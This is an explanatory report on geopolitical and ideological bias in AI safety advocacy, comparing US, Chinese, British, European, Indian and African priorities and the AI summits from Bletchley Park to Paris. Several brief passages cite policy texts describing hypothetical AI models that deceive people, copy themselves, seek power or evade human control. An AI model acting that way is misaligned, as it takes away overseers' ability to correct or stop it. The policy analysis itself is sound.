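# Geopolitical and ideological bias in AI safety advocacy, and whether regulation can be made independent of state rivalries

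## What does it mean to call AI safety advocacy biased?

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether from misuse, accidents or a loss of human control. AI safety advocacy is public argument for measures against those harms, made by governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. Opponents often call these advocates biased, meaning that the advocates have picked the dangers and remedies that suit their own country or politics.

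A dispute in September 2026 shows how the charge of bias arises. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could keep up, and urged the US to tighten its limits on chip sales to China. The next day the Global Times, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’ tactic* (2026). Both sides seemed to have a point, since slower development might well make AI safer, and the chip limits would hold China back, as Amodei openly intended.

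### States, companies and testers

Companies in the United States and China lead by a wide margin in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The best-known American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the Chinese ones include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Most American frontier models are closed, meaning customers can use them over the internet but can't download them, while Chinese companies seek wide adoption of cheaper models that anyone can download (ABC News, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, 2026).

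An open-weight model is one whose weights can be downloaded. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they largely determine how the model responds. The developer cannot recall a model after releasing it this way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of such models as a problem all states share, because releasing the weights permanently spreads the risk across borders and users can remove the safeguards fairly easily.

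Export controls are legal limits on selling goods abroad, here mainly American limits on sending China advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so that a weaker model picks up some of a stronger model's abilities without anyone copying the stronger model's weights.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) limits the term to scenarios in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, which excludes a chatbot that ignores an instruction.

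Some governments test models themselves. Britain has the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both had "safety" in their names until 2025. Governments have also held AI summits at Bletchley Park in England (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026).

People do not all mean the same thing by "AI safety". Some researchers reserve the term for catastrophes. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) documents this usage and opposes it, arguing that no sharp line separates catastrophic harms from others. Translation adds ambiguity because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) found that the word most closely associated with *anquan* in Chinese policy texts was "stability", while "safety" in American texts was associated with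 "robustness", an engineering term. Officials from the two countries can therefore sign the same statement about AI safety and act on it quite differently.

### Four choices where bias can enter

AI safety advocacy is geopolitically biased when an advocate's choices reflect a state's rivalries instead of the evidence of risk. This bias can affect at least four choices: which harms to name, whose systems to examine, which remedy to propose, and in which forum to pursue it.

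Real countries differ in many ways, so an invented example is clearer. Suppose two rival states, Norland and Sudland, have AI industries of the same size, equally good safeguards and the same record of accidents. Nobody has a reason, on this evidence, to treat them differently.

A Norland minister gives a speech on the harms of AI and dwells on propaganda from Sudland's chatbots. The minister doesn't mention that Norland's chatbots produce just as much propaganda, or that police in both countries use software that gets innocent people arrested.

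Norland's government laboratory then tests five Sudland models, gets past the safeguards of all five and publishes the results. Every finding may be accurate, but the laboratory never tried the same attacks on Norland's own models, whose safeguards would have failed just as quickly. Readers therefore conclude that only foreign models have this weakness.

Next, researchers discover that models from both countries could help an amateur make a pathogen. Norland could require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, which would guard against misuse of either country's models. Instead, it proposes banning chip sales to Sudland.

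Norland wants international AI rules to be written by a group of its allies, in which Sudland has no seat. Sudland prefers a large assembly where the countries that owe it money hold a majority. The choice of forum therefore decides a good deal about the rules before anyone has discussed AI.

A remedy can also be to regulate less. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes American officials and companies opposing safety rules in the name of national security. They use the race argument, that restricting AI at home lets a rival state take the lead.

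Ideological bias is the same kind of choice when it follows a political doctrine, at home or abroad. A party that distrusts all business regulation may play down every AI harm that a regulator could fix, including harms from a rival country's products. As a rough test to tell the two apart, if alliances changed but doctrines did not, only geopolitical bias would switch targets.

Geopolitical and ideological bias mix in practice. US Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry, a message aimed at friendly governments as much as at anyone, and in the same speech he warned about the AI of "authoritarian regimes". China's foreign ministry answered that it opposed drawing lines by ideology and stretching the concept of national security, according to Trend's *Čína sa ohradila voči politizácii technológií a obchodu*. The ministry fairly described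 a danger, but it didn't show that Vance's warning lacked evidence.

### Different dangers, different beliefs

States can disagree about priorities without being biased, because AI exposes them to different dangers. Bengio and colleagues estimate that over 50% of people use AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A state with few data centres and no frontier developer is unlikely to cause or stop a runaway research project, but it has good reason to worry about depending on systems that somebody else can switch off.

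That worry has some basis. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, an opinion piece in the state-run China Daily, report that the US government demanded that Anthropic block all foreign nationals from two advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no practical way of checking its users' nationality, so it took both models offline worldwide. Chinese models carry a similar risk. Hsu (2026), in *China's AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don't Panic*, mentions reports that the authorities in Beijing have talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about restricting overseas access. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, may have been serving India's interests when he wrote in a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report* that the Global South needs fair access to computing power and data, but countries that rely on foreign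 AI do risk losing access to it.

Honest beliefs about where the technology is heading also affect what people advocate. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion by what people expect. Some think the first state to build a vastly superhuman AI will be able to overpower all the others. Others think that nobody will be able to control such a system and that humanity may not survive. A more varied group expects AI to take over much human work without overturning the balance of power.

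Someone in the dominance camp will focus on the rival's progress, and someone who expects extinction will think the rival's nationality hardly matters, but neither is necessarily partisan. People probably do adopt convenient beliefs more readily than awkward ones, but a critic who alleges bias has to show more than a difference of emphasis.

### How an issue becomes a security matter

Security language makes drastic measures easier for a government to justify. The political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitisation in a 1998 book. As Guo and Zhang summarise it, an issue becomes a security matter when someone succeeds in presenting it as a threat to survival that calls for extraordinary measures, so security is not an objective condition. For AI, these measures might include secrecy, trade bans or emergency powers over companies.

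A speech is an attempt, and *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) stresses that it succeeds only if the audience, whether a legislature or the wider public, accepts that the threat is real and tolerates the response.

An advocate can present AI itself as the threat, which supports slowing development, or a rival's AI as the threat, which supports speeding it up. Amodei did some of each. President Donald Trump kept the claim about China but rejected the rest, calling the push for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). That same weekend, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published his own warning that AI in hostile hands could threaten China's political, institutional and ideological security.

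Deadlines make a securitising argument more persuasive. An Anthropic paper on competition with China maintained that only a limited time remained to set its terms. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accused the company of strategically deploying a state of emergency. It argued that export controls look best if AI transforms the world within a few years. If the transformation takes a decade or more, China has time to build its own chip industry, and the controls may have sped up that effort.

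Securitisation theory describes how a threat gets its political status, but it doesn't measure how large the threat is. Calling a danger "securitised" therefore doesn't mean that it is exaggerated. Governments also securitise real dangers, such as an approaching army.

### Why a motive does not refute a claim

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging whether a claim is true by its source. It is common in arguments about AI and China. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) carried a Global Times report in which Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Amodei wanted to protect his company from Chinese competitors.

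Amodei also predicted that a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Even if Xiao is right, Anthropic's market share has no bearing on whether that prediction is correct.

The same standard applies to the critics. The Global Times is part of the Chinese Communist Party's press and has obvious interests. But in the same report, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei asks for China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. That objection addresses the content of the proposal, so it needs an answer regardless of who publishes it.

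A speaker's motives matter in judging how far to trust them. Alexandr Wang, whose AI company Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, told a congressional subcommittee that China was far outspending the United States on AI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Listeners can check that claim by comparing the budgets. A company's report that an unreleased model behaved alarmingly in a private test is harder to check. Because a reputation for building powerful systems can raise a company's value, listeners have good reason to ask for outside confirmation before believing the report, but no reason yet to call it false.

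Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, separates Amodei's motives from his claims. He agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, and grants that the concern is genuine. But he notes that Anthropic is winning that race, and asks whether the industry should police itself. Abiri is harsher about motives and thinks the race argument survives because it serves companies and politicians. He also tests what the argument assumes, for example that a technological lead gained by dropping safety rules would last.

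### The same-standard test

Motives are hard to observe, so the following chapters use the simpler check of whether the speaker would accept the same standard applied to their own side.

Distillation is a good case for this test. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models. China's commerce ministry replied that many AI companies use the technique, as Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported, and Beijing has also accused Washington of a double standard. The test treats each position as a general rule. If nobody may distil a competitor's model without permission, Washington should be willing to punish an American company for doing it. If distillation is normal practice, Beijing should accept American companies distilling the best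 Chinese models against their owners' wishes. If either government refused, that would suggest its rule is really about who benefits, though it would not show how much harm distillation does.

One limit of the test is that unequal risks can justify unequal treatment. An inspector who spends more time at a chemical plant than at a bakery is not necessarily biased, and a model with poor safeguards deserves stricter handling than one with good safeguards, whichever country it comes from. A speaker can allow for this by basing the rule on the feature that creates the risk and leaving nationality out of it. The speaker then has to say whether the rule would still apply if their own side had that feature.

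Amodei's case for treating China differently rests partly on its being an autocracy. He does not consider the United States one, so he can accept a rule against autocracies knowing it would not restrict his own country. A better question for him would be whether friendly autocracies should lose access to chips too.

The other limit is that a symmetric rule can still favour the stronger party. Suppose Norland is a year ahead of Sudland and both agree to halve their speed. Sudland will then need two years to reach Norland's current level. Amodei openly presented this as an attraction, writing that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

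A worldwide ban on releasing the weights of frontier models would also formally apply to everyone equally, but it would restrict Chinese companies far more than American ones, since most American frontier models are already closed. Even equal burdens may not stay equal without verification, which lets each party to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. If outsiders can inspect one country's data centres but not its rival's, only the first country has to keep its promise. A speaker's willingness to follow its own rule is therefore better evidence of good faith when the rule would burden that speaker.

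## Which AI harms do governments stress, and why do they differ?

A government may stress one AI harm over another because it is following the evidence, so a ranking that no government drew up is a useful comparison. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025.

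Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, by spreading 100 points over five levels of severity. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to privacy, rights or democracy. Five risks scored highest in a scenario where governments and companies carry on as they are: AI systems with dangerous capabilities (such as deception or weapons design), hasty competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Their average scores were between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, so their order means very little. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false information.

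This baseline is rough, and it isn't neutral. Of the 211 experts whose region the study records, 167 came from North America or Europe and two from Africa. Saeri and colleagues give no results by region, so their study cannot show whether Asian experts ranked the harms differently from American ones. Some participants nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than most. The severity scale also reflects a political position, because it classes an authoritarian takeover as a severe harm, a standard the Chinese Communist Party would be unlikely to accept.

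The ranking is most useful for spotting harms that specialists rate highly but a government ignores. There may be a reason for the omission that is worth finding.

### The United States before and after January 2025

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). The order listed fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation first among AI's harms, followed by lost jobs, weaker competition and threats to national security. One of its eight principles tied AI policy to equity and civil rights.

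Biden's order also addressed catastrophic risks. It defined a class of powerful models by what they might do, such as helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. This list covered most of the risks the experts later ranked highest, but not the AI race itself. Biden treated the speed of AI progress as a reason for the United States to lead, although he also promised to promote safety principles with other nations, including competitors.

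Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). Another order that month required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to write a new action plan (Federal Register, 2025).

The Safety Institute became CAISI before the plan appeared. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the change on 3 June in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He complained that censorship and regulation had been justified as national security, and wanted the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list omits discrimination and loss of control. The department also told CAISI to look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems, and to guard American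 technology against "burdensome" regulation by foreign governments. The last task is trade policy and seems unlikely to prevent any harm from AI.

The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. Its text, in ETO AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), recommends that the federal standards agency, NIST, delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its guide to managing AI risk. The experts in the Delphi study disagreed with the plan on at least two of these topics. They put false information in their top five, and they gave environmental harm a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe even if governments and companies took sensible precautions, although only 34 of them claimed expertise on it.

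On the day he published the plan, Trump also signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). Biden's order had treated bias as AI systems unfairly putting some people at a disadvantage, whereas Trump's treats it mainly as the result of trying to correct for that disadvantage. It cites an image generator that changed the race of popes and Vikings, and calls DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI". Safety campaigners usually reserve the phrase "existential threat" for human extinction. Brookings, a Washington think tank, called Trump's view of equity the inverse of Biden's.

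Between July 2024 and July 2025, America's alliances and rivalries stayed much the same, while the governing party's doctrine changed. The reversal on discrimination and misinformation therefore looks like ideological bias, in one administration or in both. The attention to adversaries' systems is due more to geopolitics. Commercial interests probably mattered too. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the plan's opposition to state-level AI rules closely matched what several large companies had asked for.

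Some priorities stayed the same after the change of president. Both administrations worried about biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the plan recommended research on controlling AI systems and understanding how they work internally.

### Britain drops a word and a subject

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute four months before the Americans renamed theirs. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. He told a parliamentary committee in writing that the name was changed because the institute focuses on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, 2025). The government added that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech (Fortune, 2025).

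People disagreed about how much had changed. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said its focus had been on security from the start, and Kyle insisted the work would stay the same. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

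British history partly supports Hogarth. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), British politicians in the late 2010s focused on bias, privacy and the power of technology companies. In 2018 a House of Lords committee thought AI's real risks were "far more mundane" than superintelligence. The government created the Safety Institute only after ChatGPT had made more extreme dangers seem plausible, and it left most everyday uses of AI to existing regulators. A British job applicant whom an algorithm rejects unfairly can still rely on equality law, so the institute's silence about bias is a much smaller omission than silence from the whole government would be.

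Still, the government had its own reasons for the change. Kyle said it would help to "unleash AI and grow the economy", and his department's press release (DSIT, 2025) tied the new name to that winter's plan for AI-led renewal. The announcement came three days after Vance, speaking in Paris, had attacked excessive regulation. As Ritchie and colleagues point out, Britain has neither America's influence over the AI industry nor the EU's large market, so it has good reason to specialise in something Washington will welcome. None of this proves that Kyle was trying to please the Americans, since he may have wanted to spend a limited budget on threats that other British regulators could not assess.

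### China's rules begin with political content

Chinese officials have regulated what chatbots may say more strictly than almost anything else about them. The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies brought into force in August 2023. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony, and democracy and freedom as the party understands them. The measures prohibit content that incites subversion, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. They also prohibit terrorist material, pornography and harmful false information, and require providers to take steps against discrimination.

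A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024 sets two tests for chatbots. A company writes at least 500 questions that its model ought to refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The company then writes another 500 that the model ought to answer, on subjects that include China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5%. The chatbot therefore has to discuss politics acceptably, because a developer can't pass by making it silent on the subject.

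Officials have given loss of control more attention since then. The same committee issued an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 that covers flaws in models and data as well as misuse. Near the end, its list of risks includes the possibility of future AI systems copying themselves, seeking power and trying to take control from humans. Version 2.0, issued a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles and covered the dangers of open-weight models in more detail. But companies face no penalty for ignoring the framework, which is only guidance, whereas the rules on political content are binding.

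Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution offers an explanation for these priorities, summarised from The New York Times in The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?* American companies use AI to build better AI, so Americans worry about a feedback loop that escapes human control. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have limited computing power, so they see such a loop as a long way off. Chan thinks Beijing's leaders are more afraid that somebody will use AI to start a mass movement strong enough to bring down the Communist Party.

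The wording of China's rules supports his view. The Interim Measures require a service to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if it can influence public opinion or has "social mobilisation" capacity. Chen Yixin's warning in September 2026, which focused on political and ideological security, also supports his view.

China's limited computing power is a less convincing reason for calm. If an American company lost control of its research, the consequences could reach China even if Chinese laboratories had few chips. Chinese leaders may feel less responsible for the danger, but they are almost as exposed to it. The 2025 framework suggests that at least some officials recognize this. American export controls also keep Chinese computing power scarce, so if Chan is right, Washington's policy makes Chinese companies less concerned about the risk that worries American safety researchers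 most.

Some Chinese scholars worry more about the economy. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University, compares the American hope for superintelligence to a Daoist's search for immortality, and prefers China's emphasis on specialised systems with practical uses. He often meets officials, though his essay is not a government document. He expects AI to destroy jobs and sharpen social conflict. Both the workers who would lose their jobs and a party that bases its claim to rule on prosperity and order have good reason to fear that.

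The Interim Measures restrict companies but do not protect Chinese citizens from the state's own use of AI for surveillance and censorship.

### American and Chinese rules on what models may say

The United States and China both now have rules about the political content of AI models, so they can be compared directly. The American rules combine Trump's order with instructions from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025).

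| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Vendors that sell large language models to federal agencies | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China |
| What they must do | Make models truthful, and avoid building in partisan judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them | Uphold core socialist values and prevent banned content |
| How officials check | Agencies request documents, and may request the vendor's own bias tests | Regulators assess and register services that could sway or mobilise the public |
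| What happens on a breach | The agency can end the contract, and the vendor pays the cost of removing the model | Regulators can order corrections or suspend the service, and other laws add penalties |
| What falls outside | Private use, and national security systems | Research and services not open to the public in China |

The American and Chinese rules differ greatly in legal force. Trump's order states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market, and an American company can sell a chatbot, however partisan, to anyone except federal agencies. Chinese companies do not have that freedom when they offer chatbots to the public in China. The American instructions also expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them.

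Federal contracts may still influence what other customers get, since training one model is cheaper for a developer than training two. But enforcement looks fairly weak. Hickok (2026) criticised the budget office for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for requiring little scrutiny of existing contracts.

The rules also differ in their aims. Beijing openly requires models to favour an ideology, while Washington asks for neutrality. But the only dogma that Trump's order names is DEI, and all three of its examples of bias are ones conservatives object to. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reported that he spoke of "woke Marxist lunacy" when he signed it. In December the budget office repeated the neutrality principle almost word for word but left out "such as DEI". On paper, the contract terms now apply equally to a model whose developer has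 built in a conservative slant. If an agency cancelled a contract over such a model, that would show that the government accepts its own standard.

OMB also lets agencies ask whether a developer has trained a model abroad or altered it to satisfy a foreign government. That question would apply both to a model shaped by Chinese censors and to one that an American company had adjusted to comply with European law, so officials could use it against an ally's regulations as well as a rival's.

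China is also inconsistent. Its foreign ministry objected to Vance drawing ideological lines in AI, while its regulators require ideological loyalty from every public chatbot. The ministry could reply that each country may set its own rules at home, but then it would have to accept that the US government can refuse to buy models that don't suit American politics.

### Europe starts from rights, India from growth

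The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. It bans some uses, such as social scoring and most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. It also sets strict requirements for systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. Separate obligations for the most capable general-purpose models cover catastrophic risks. A 2025 code of practice for developers of these models names four: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

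The Act conspicuously exempts military systems, so it covers a biased hiring tool but not an autonomous weapon. The legal explanation is that EU treaties leave national security to the member states and give the EU its strongest powers over the single market, so European legislators naturally describe AI harms as product faults. The Act is also consistent with self-interest, since Europe has few frontier developers apart from France's Mistral and the costs of regulating the most capable models fall mainly on foreign companies. But it also imposes large costs on European banks, employers and hospitals, which a purely protectionist law would have spared.

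India's technology ministry published AI governance guidelines in November 2025. Their list of risks starts with malicious uses such as deepfakes and also includes discrimination and loss of control. One of the seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint", and the ministry saw no need yet for a separate AI law. India has a large software industry but relies on foreign chips and models, so it gains from rapid adoption and would suffer if those supplies stopped. The guidelines accordingly count market concentration and geopolitical instability among the causes of systemic risk. American and Chinese officials have less reason to stress systemic risk of this kind, because their own governments could cause it.

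### African governments talk mostly about development

In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) studied how African governments present AI in public. They read 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten countries and the African Union, dating from 2023 to 2026. They also assessed the AI strategies of the African Union and thirteen countries, coding each for tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety and institutional detail.

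The study divides safety concerns into proximate and structural risks. Proximate risks come from systems already in use and include disinformation, biased algorithms, surveillance and cybercrime. Structural risks take longer to appear and are harder for one country to manage. For example, a few companies or states might gain too much power, or advanced systems might pursue goals that conflict with human welfare.

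All thirteen national strategies strongly emphasized development. Their attention to safety varied much more. Nigeria's and Morocco's strategies rated high on safety, while six others, including Egypt's and Senegal's, rated low. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium to high on safety, but its leaders' speeches scored low. When governments discussed risks, they concentrated on disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs, and said little about structural dangers.

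Iluobe and Selvan suggest several reasons. Governments that are short of money for hospitals and electricity may see AI safety as a luxury, though they think this explanation is incomplete because many AI harms have already reached Africa. Disinformation and privacy violations have identifiable victims and fit existing laws, and deepfakes often target politicians personally. Large technology companies also influence which problems governments discuss.

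The researchers used a small sample, translated only some of the available material, and reported no check on whether another reader would have coded the documents the same way. The boundary between the two kinds of risk is also unclear. Kenya's strategy discusses "data colonialism" and the power of platforms, which sound like structural concerns about dependency. African governments may worry about concentrated power more than the study suggests, but call it a question of sovereignty. The paper's acknowledgements thank attendees at an effective altruism conference. Many members of that movement prioritize long-term catastrophes, which may have influenced which omissions the researchers noticed, though it does not make their coding wrong.

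### Do states simply face different dangers?

Many of these differences could reflect the harms each country has experienced rather than bias. Evidence from Africa fits this explanation quite well. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., 2025), written by researchers and practitioners from the continent, describes altered audio and social media bots that inflamed ethnic tension during Kenya's 2022 elections. It also reports that deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech worsened ethnic conflict during Ethiopia's Tigray war. A government that has seen such harms could prioritize disinformation over runaway AI research for that reason alone.

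African worries about dependency also have a factual basis. Segun and colleagues cite Huawei's plans to invest $430 million in African data centres and Microsoft's growing cloud business, and accuse China and the United States of "something of a digital land grab". Di recommends almost exactly that, urging China to win over third countries with a "land-grabbing" mentality and to sell its AI at a loss where necessary.

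But exposure can't explain the American reversal. Americans faced the same risk of discrimination from hiring software on 19 January 2025 as on 21 January, after the change of president. Exposure better explains the priorities that stayed the same, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

A country's exposure to a harm also does little to explain how its government treats surveillance. Segun and colleagues put the misuse of facial recognition near the top of their list, with examples from Zimbabwe and Uganda, where police said cameras had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects. Yet surveillance is not among the concerns that Iluobe and Selvan found most often in official documents. Citizens and governments in the same country are exposed to different harms, since a minister can lose an election because of a deepfake, while police cameras mainly threaten the minister's opponents.

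The same distinction applies to Chan's account of China. An AI-driven mass movement would endanger the Communist Party, so the party's fear is reasonable from its own point of view. Such a movement might or might not harm the Chinese public, and Chinese law makes that question risky to discuss.

Competition between developers and states is an even harder case for the exposure theory, because everybody is exposed to it. The experts ranked it equal to weapons and cyberattacks, and gave it a 16.6% chance of leading to catastrophe within five years. The White House called its 2025 plan "Winning the Race". An administration that wants to win has little reason to list its own haste as a hazard, even if its officials privately agree with the experts.

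## How did the AI summits change what governments say about safety?

Governments held four AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026. While a government can describe AI's dangers however it likes in its own laws, at a summit it has to agree on wording that other governments, including its rivals, will accept. None of the summits produced a treaty, and a country that ignores a summit declaration faces no penalty. But diplomats negotiate the declarations in advance, so when a word disappears between one summit and the next, the removal was probably deliberate.

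### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain called the first summit to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The hosts capped attendance at 100 people from 30 countries, most of them fairly advanced in AI, as the Washington think tank CSIS noted in *France's AI Action Summit*.

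In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), twenty-eight countries and the EU warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The declaration covers deliberate misuse and failures of control, and the countries were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They included the United States, China, India and three African states (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda). New Zealand joined a year later.

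The declaration also covers bias, privacy and the gap between rich and poor countries' access to technology. It lets each country classify risks according to its "national circumstances", which probably made it easier for the United States and China to agree, since neither had to change anything at home.

The American delegation wanted a broader definition of danger. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a speech in London on the summit's first day, Harris (2023) called AI-made bioweapons a profound threat. But she asked whether a young father's imprisonment because of biased facial recognition was not also "existential" for his family. So even among the rich countries at Bletchley, people disagreed about how much attention catastrophes deserved.

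On the second day, a smaller group discussed how governments and companies could test models together. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists leaders from ten countries and the EU, along with companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. China, which had helped to describe the danger the day before, is not on the list and had no part in the testing plan.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit and added innovation and inclusivity to its agenda. But the governments attending also wrote more precisely about dangerous AI than they had at Bletchley.

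The Seoul summit produced two main government texts, both in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024). Leaders of the ten countries that had taken part in the testing session at Bletchley, along with the EU, which had also taken part, signed a declaration that promised to promote "democratic values" and supported cooperation between AI safety institutes. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement about severe risks.

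The ministers gave two examples of severe risks. A model might give terrorists or other non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to define thresholds beyond which a model would be too dangerous without extra safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

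The Independent reported that China took part in the talks but did not sign the ministers' statement. The report gave no reason. Brazil and Ireland, which had both agreed to the Bletchley text, are also missing from the list of signatories. China may have held back because the ministers promised to promote outside evaluations of risky models developed in their own countries and to share testing methods through their safety institutes. China had no comparable institute at the time, but this explanation is only a guess. The statement's references to human rights are unlikely to be the reason, because China had agreed to similar ones in the Bletchley text.

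In Seoul, sixteen developers from the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to China Daily (2024). Each company promised to publish a framework before the French summit, setting out the level at which it considered risks intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The signatories included Zhipu AI, the Chinese start-up now called Z.ai, so a Chinese company accepted the idea of thresholds when its government had not.

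The companies' promises were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds. CSIS found that many had kept their promises by the time of the Paris summit, but none presented its framework there. They preferred to show off new products.

### Paris, February 2025

President Emmanuel Macron of France wanted the event to attract investment. His government renamed it the AI Action Summit, co-hosted it with India, invited more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, and announced commitments of more than €109 billion for French AI. Macron also answered Donald Trump's "drill, baby, drill" with "plug, baby, plug", advertising France's nuclear power to companies looking for electricity.

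The summit's statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), is about sharing AI's benefits, protecting jobs and limiting AI's energy use. It commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits but mentions the risks of AI only once, in a promise to address risks to "information integrity". It does not include the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then.

Safety campaigners were unhappy with this. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, urged countries not to sign, and Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity". Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed anyway, as did the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain refused.

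### Vance's speech and the two refusals

US Vice President JD Vance opened his speech at the AI Action Summit in Paris by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He said that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that governments should avoid excessive regulation, that AI should be free of ideological bias and authoritarian censorship, and that the technology should create jobs for American workers. He also said the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", a line The Spectator highlighted in *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*.

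Vance aimed much of this at Europe. He complained that the EU's Digital Services Act made American companies police "so-called misinformation", and that the EU's data protection law burdened small firms with legal costs. He left before Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave her speech.

Despite his opening, Vance did talk about dangerous AI. He said "hostile foreign adversaries" had used it to rewrite history, spy on users and censor speech, according to Grabien's transcript, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. He also said some regimes had stolen AI to strengthen their armies and intelligence services. DeepSeek had released a powerful free model the month before, and Vance warned that relying on cheap technology of this kind meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", the German broadcaster DW reported.

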